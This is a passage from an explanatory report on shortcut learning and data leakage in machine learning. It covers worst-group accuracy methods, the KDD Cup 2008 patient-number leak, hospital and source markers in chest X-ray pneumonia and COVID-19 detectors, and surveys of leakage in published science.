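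Their comparison also includes two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments. The figures are accuracies on the worst-performing group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
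| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| GroupDRO | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The gains are large on images and modest on text. MAT also lowered average accuracy somewhat, for example from 97.3% with standard training to 90.4% on Waterbirds. Bayat and colleagues copied the JTT and AFR results from earlier papers, so small differences between methods mean little. All the methods in the table used group labels in the validation data to choose the final model. Without those labels, MAT still reached 89.9% on CelebA, but on CivilComments its lead over standard training shrank to less than one point.

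Methods that automatically find exceptions assume that a network learns the spurious cue first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for the early stage of training in a simplified model. Retraining only the last layer also assumes that the earlier layers have kept the core cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* notes that such assumptions about what networks learn still lack a theoretical basis. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with early layers contributing mostly by encoding the spurious cue and later layers by losing the core cue. Retraining the last layer may therefore not recover some of the lost information.

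General-purpose methods have given mixed results. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Hiding a random 20% of pixels in both training and testing raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. In Shah and colleagues' data, neither averaging networks nor adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, helped. Averaging probably had different effects because Carter's networks relied on different pixels, so an average drew on more of them, while Shah's networks all relied on the same simple feature.

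*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes simplicity bias as having no known generic solution. It proposes removing the dominant directions from each training step, which forces the network to also learn other features. With this method, the network learned the complex features in a difficult test dataset without any information about which cue was spurious.

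### When two cues always agree

Methods that reweight or rebalance the data depend on examples in which the spurious cue and the core cue disagree. If every star is in a star position and every moon in a moon position, there are no such examples to give more weight. A first model that uses location makes no errors, so JTT and MAT have nothing to correct.

No method can identify the right cue from the inputs and labels alone, just as none could choose between the two stories behind the first bit of the record number.

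The problem remains even when the cues sometimes disagree. *ZIN* (2022) proves that data pooled from several environments always fit a second explanation, in which different features are spurious and reliable. Suppose two clinics contribute equal numbers of patients. Cue A is right for 85% of patients in both clinics, while cue B is right for 80% in one and 90% in the other. If the two cues make their errors independently, both are right for 85% of the pooled patients, and swapping their names leaves the pooled data unchanged. Adding a column that names the clinic shows that only B's link with the label varies between clinics.

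That column helps only if the clinics differ in a way that exposes the unreliable feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that too little diversity among environments makes it statistically impossible to recover the reliable features. In its main result, every spurious direction in the data has to show up as a difference between some environments. If A and B were both right for every patient in both clinics, knowing the clinic would not help identify which one is reliable.

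A method that makes networks learn several cues can reduce the information needed to choose between them, although it does not make the choice itself. If one network has learned shape and another has learned location, a single labelled image of a star at the top left is enough to tell which network to keep.

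## Identifiers and source markers found in real data

Researchers planted the misleading cue in the neural network experiments, but one appeared by accident in the data for the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest. The patient numbers predicted who had breast cancer. They also helped predict it for patients outside the training set, which a social security number would not do.

### The patient number in the KDD Cup

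Siemens Medical Solutions supplied the data for KDD Cup 2008. *KDD Cup 2008 and the Workshop on Mining Medical Data* (Krishnapuram, 2008), the call for participation, describes the task as detecting breast cancer early from X-ray images. The training set covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, with two images of each breast. Siemens software had picked out suspicious regions, called candidates, and described each by its position and 117 numerical features, which the organisers did not explain. Of the 102,294 candidates, 623 were malignant.

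The winning team described its entry in *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008). When the team plotted the candidates by patient number, the numbers fell into separate ranges with very different cancer rates:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
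| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The team chose the boundary at 4,870,000 after looking at the labels, so the contrast between the last two rows may have looked larger by chance. But the pattern also held in the contest's test data. The team replaced the number with a feature that had four values, one for each range.

Perlich and colleagues suspected that the organisers had combined data from several institutions, perhaps including a screening centre where few patients had cancer and a treatment centre where many did. The organisers later said instead that they had taken examples from different time periods to get more cancer cases. Under either explanation, the range of the number is a source marker.

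In the main task, contestants ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be malignant. The score measured the share of cancer patients a ranking detected at between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image. The highest possible score was 0.1, so a ranking that scored 0.08 detected 80% of the cancer patients on average over that range.

To compare methods, the team split the training patients into two halves. A linear classifier scored 0.0834 without the four-value feature and 0.0882 with it. The half used for testing had 59 cancer patients, so the feature helped find about three more of them, though some of that gain could be luck. The final entry added other improvements and scored 0.0933 on the contest's test set, while the runner-up scored 0.089 (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009, *Medical Data Mining*). The gain from the patient number was about as large as the winning margin.

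In a later interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Perlich recalled an improvement of "easily thirty percent". The published scores fit that figure only if it refers to the relative drop in the share of patients missed, from 16.6% to 11.8%.

The number made a much bigger difference in the other task, which was to produce the longest possible list of patients who were certainly healthy. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the number, the team's models typically placed a cancer patient among the first 200 or so training patients. With it, the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100, because the models listed everyone whose number was above 4,870,000 first. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and credited the number for its large lead over the next best entry.

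A search for the fewest features would not have found this pattern. In a table with one row per patient, FOCUS could select the raw number alone, and a learner that looked up individual numbers would fail on the test patients. The four-value feature works on test patients, but FOCUS would reject it as insufficient because three of the four ranges contain both ill and healthy people. In the contest's own table, which had one row per candidate, even the raw number did not determine the label, since patients with cancer also had benign candidates. The winners found the ranges by plotting the data, not by preferring few features, and used them alongside all 117 image features.

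The ranges would be useless at a new clinic that issued its own numbers. If the clinic numbered its patients from 1, the model would treat the first 20,000 as members of the group with a 36% cancer rate, even if they had only come for routine screening. The contest's test set could not reveal this problem because its patients came from the same sources as the training patients.

In a guest lecture described in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), Perlich said that a model should ignore a new patient's number if it lies outside the known ranges, but that using the number may be the best approach if the hospital still numbers patients the same way. Rosset and colleagues add that whether using the number is legitimate depends on how patients came to be in each range. It is illegitimate if they were there because they had cancer, but would be legitimate if the ranges stood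 for regions with different cancer rates. In that case, the region itself would make a better feature.

### Why deleting the number was not enough

A student at the lecture suggested that the organisers should have renumbered the patients at random. Perlich doubted that this would solve the problem, because patients from the same source could have other things in common.

Perlich and colleagues had already tested this by training a classifier to predict, from the 117 image features, which range a patient's number fell in. They used only benign candidates because malignant ones are much more common in some ranges than in others. The classifier identified patients numbered below 20,000 with an AUC of 0.865 and those above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. In the interview, Perlich explained that each machine has its own calibration, so the average grey level of an image can reveal where it was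 taken.

The team concluded that every contestant had probably benefited from differences between the sources, even those who ignored the patient number. The evidence for this is indirect. Over a third of the patients in the lowest range had cancer, and the benign candidates in their images may look different for medical reasons. The test also measured how much the features reveal about the source, but not how much the cancer classifiers relied on it.

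Perlich does not regard trying the number as a mistake. Including it in a model exposed the fault in the data, which a more cautious analyst would have missed by deleting the column and trusting the inflated score.

### Defining and detecting leakage

This problem is usually called leakage. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target (the label) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The same column can be legitimate in one project and a leak in another, depending on how people will use the model.

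Perlich's team won another contest in 2008, on identifying patients with pneumonia from hospital records, where the leak came from an attempt to hide the answer. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia code from each record's list of diagnoses, so a record that had listed only pneumonia now listed nothing. Another column still marked it as a medical record, so it had to be a case of pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly better than the runner-up's 0.83. The team's winning entry had an AUC of 0.88, and their software for building features automatically reached the same score without a hand-made feature for the trace, so a model can use a leak that its developers have not noticed.

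Held-out data from the same table won't expose a leak like this, because the test rows went through the same preparation as the training rows. Rosset and colleagues recommend exploring the data before modelling, as they did when they plotted the patient numbers. They also advise analysts to decide in advance what accuracy is plausible and to investigate any model that does much better. On the pneumonia data, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 when it treated the number of diagnoses as a quantity, and 0.88 when it treated each number as a separate category. Such a large gain from a small change should raise suspicion, and here the categories had allowed the model to single out the records with no diagnoses. Finally, they suggest trying the model early under the conditions in which people will use it.

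*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) studies engineering students who drop out. Its first models had a perfect F1 score and a perfect AUC in every fold, which the paper calls virtually impossible for noisy educational data. After the researchers removed the leaking variables, the F1 score fell to about 0.94. That is still high, and other leaks could remain.

To prevent leakage, Rosset and colleagues recommend separating the data by time. If a model at time t has to predict an outcome at a later time t + Δt, every feature in the training data should have the value it had at time t. Kaufman and colleagues develop this into a general method called learn-predict separation, which keeps anything unavailable at prediction time out of the learning stage.

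The time rule is often hard to follow because databases overwrite old values. At IBM, Rosset's colleagues tried to predict which companies would buy WebSphere, an IBM product, and wanted to use the text of the companies' websites. They had only the current websites, and companies that had already bought WebSphere often mentioned it there. The modellers deleted the obvious words by hand but could not be sure they had removed every trace.

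In another of Perlich's examples, an online shop wanted to predict who would buy jewellery. The model used each customer's spending in all other categories, and its best prospects were people who had spent nothing in those categories. The database listed only people who had bought something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. If the purchases had been dated, the shop could have used past spending to predict later purchases, and the pattern would have disappeared.

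Rosset and colleagues write that a successful separation by time guarantees no leakage, but it does not protect a model against source markers. Staff know which hospital a patient is in before they make a diagnosis, so a hospital column passes the time test, yet it may still mislead a model used elsewhere.

### Recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray

A model can learn which hospital an image came from even if the table has no hospital column. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

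"Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs" (Zech et al., 2018) describes a study of pneumonia detection and a separate neural network trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. The second network was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Laterality markers, the letters radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right, were among the parts of the image that influenced its answer.

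In the pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai, the hospital predicts pneumonia well. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

The table gives the AUC of the pneumonia networks. Patients in the test sets did not appear in the training sets.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
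|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On each hospital's images, the network trained on both hospitals was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. It seemed excellent on the pooled test set, but there, in about 73% of all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly.

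The network trained on pooled data had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, the hospital left out of training. This is the highest value in the Indiana column, so pooling did not make the network worse at a new hospital, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. However, the pooled test gave an AUC of 0.931, which overestimated how well the network would perform at a new hospital.

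Differences between the hospitals could have other causes. For example, people labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software extracted the labels from the other two hospitals' written reports. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only how pneumonia was distributed between NIH and Mount Sinai. Each training group had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one group, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In others, one hospital had 9% and the other 1%, or one had 9.9% and the other 0.1%.

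When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about equally well on the pooled test set and in Indiana. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the pooled AUC rose significantly, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is much better evidence that the network used a source marker than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital would be, because the hospitals and labelling methods stayed the same.

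Networks could also recognise the department within Mount Sinai where an X-ray was taken, such as an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Departments can have very different rates of disease, so even data from a single hospital can contain source markers.

### COVID-19 detectors

Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, but many early COVID-19 detectors learned from data in which the source completely determined the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset of this kind to reproduce the published systems. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from NIH. A column recording the source would be a consistent subset of size one, so FOCUS could end its search with that column alone.

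Image sources can differ in their patients as well as their X-ray machines. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that for most published COVID-19 detectors, the images of patients without the disease came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network can separate the two groups by body size.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks like those in the published systems. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative examples came from the same region. These networks also did well on their own held-out images and badly on the other dataset. Taking all the images from one region was therefore not enough to remove the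 differences between sources. The Spanish images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while those with COVID-19 came from a wider range of hospitals and a different period.

A drop like this could also occur because the disease looked different in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while many patients with a positive laboratory test have none. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a fixed network.

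To find out which cues mattered, they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker in the style common among the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

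These edits prove that the networks responded to cues with no medical meaning, but they don't prove that the networks ignored the lungs. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These generative networks added or removed markers and altered the borders, but they also changed the lungs in ways that match real signs of the disease.

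An external test can miss some shortcuts. The patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam were recognisable in both datasets, and if either is linked to COVID-19 in both, a network can use it and still pass the test. From this and the loss of half the performance, DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They did not measure that share directly, so it is less certain than the effect of swapping a marker.

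Another way to test a detector is to keep the same images but change which patients count as positive. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* does this with patients from a hospital trust in Leeds, some of whom had pneumonia from other causes. One version of the test counts those patients as positive, as well as the COVID-19 patients. If a COVID-19 detector does well on this version, it may be recognising pneumonia in general.

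### How common these failures are

People usually discover cases like the KDD Cup because they notice a strange pattern or a score that seems too good. These cases show that the failure happens outside the laboratory, but we can't use them to estimate how often, since nobody counts the datasets in which a similar fault went unnoticed.

Surveys give a rough idea of the scale. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews by researchers looking for errors in their own fields, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. As of May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews.

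Kapoor and Narayanan present their count as a lower bound. They did not draw a systematic sample, and most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers, so the reviews would have missed errors in the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that the total of about 650 is "a vast underestimate". They may well be right, but the list cannot be used to estimate an error rate for science as a whole. Rates also vary between reviews, with one finding problems in 156 of 171 papers on law and another in 18 of 122 on brain imaging.

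Most of the listed errors do not involve identifiers or source markers. Many papers had no separate test set, or selected features using the test rows. Seven of the 41 reviews mention illegitimate features, and six mention sampling bias, which includes testing a model in one region and making claims about others. Eleven mention dependence between training and test data, the category that covers record-wise splits. The list is not detailed enough to show how many papers had a patient number or a hospital marker in their data.

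One of the illegitimate features was the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. FOCUS might well select that column because it could nearly separate the labels by itself, but most other learners would too. To show that a preference for few features is responsible, someone would have to train models on the same data with and without that preference and compare how heavily they relied on the suspect column. None of the medical imaging studies did this. Their networks received whole images, and simplicity bias is more likely than a limit on the number of inputs to explain which cue the networks used.

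Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much leakage inflates scores by adding it to 2,047 clean tables. Scaling the features with test rows included, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by 0.005 at most. Choosing among models by their test scores inflated it by 0.040 on average. Selecting features with the test rows included made little difference in ordinary tables, but added 0.018 to the AUC on average in 49 tables with more than one feature for every ten rows.

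Roth also studied tables with dated rows, where a random split lets a model train on later rows and predict earlier ones. In 14 datasets with genuine dates, the random split raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 compared with a split by time. A random split alone doesn't reveal this difference, just as the pooled test in the pneumonia study didn't reveal that the network would do worse in Indiana.

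*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on identifiers. Sharma added a meaningless category column to eight datasets and target-encoded it, replacing each category with the average label of its rows. The correct procedure computes these averages from the training rows alone, while the leaky one uses all rows, so each test row's own label contributes to its encoded value. The table shows the resulting inflation for logistic regression.

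| Rows per category | Inflation of the AUC |
|---|---|
| About 2 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.006 |

In a category with c rows, a test row's own label makes up about 1/c of the encoded value, so the leak grows as the categories get smaller. A unique identifier is the extreme case, with one row per category. If an analyst applied the leaky procedure to a column of social security numbers, each patient's encoded value would be that patient's diagnosis.
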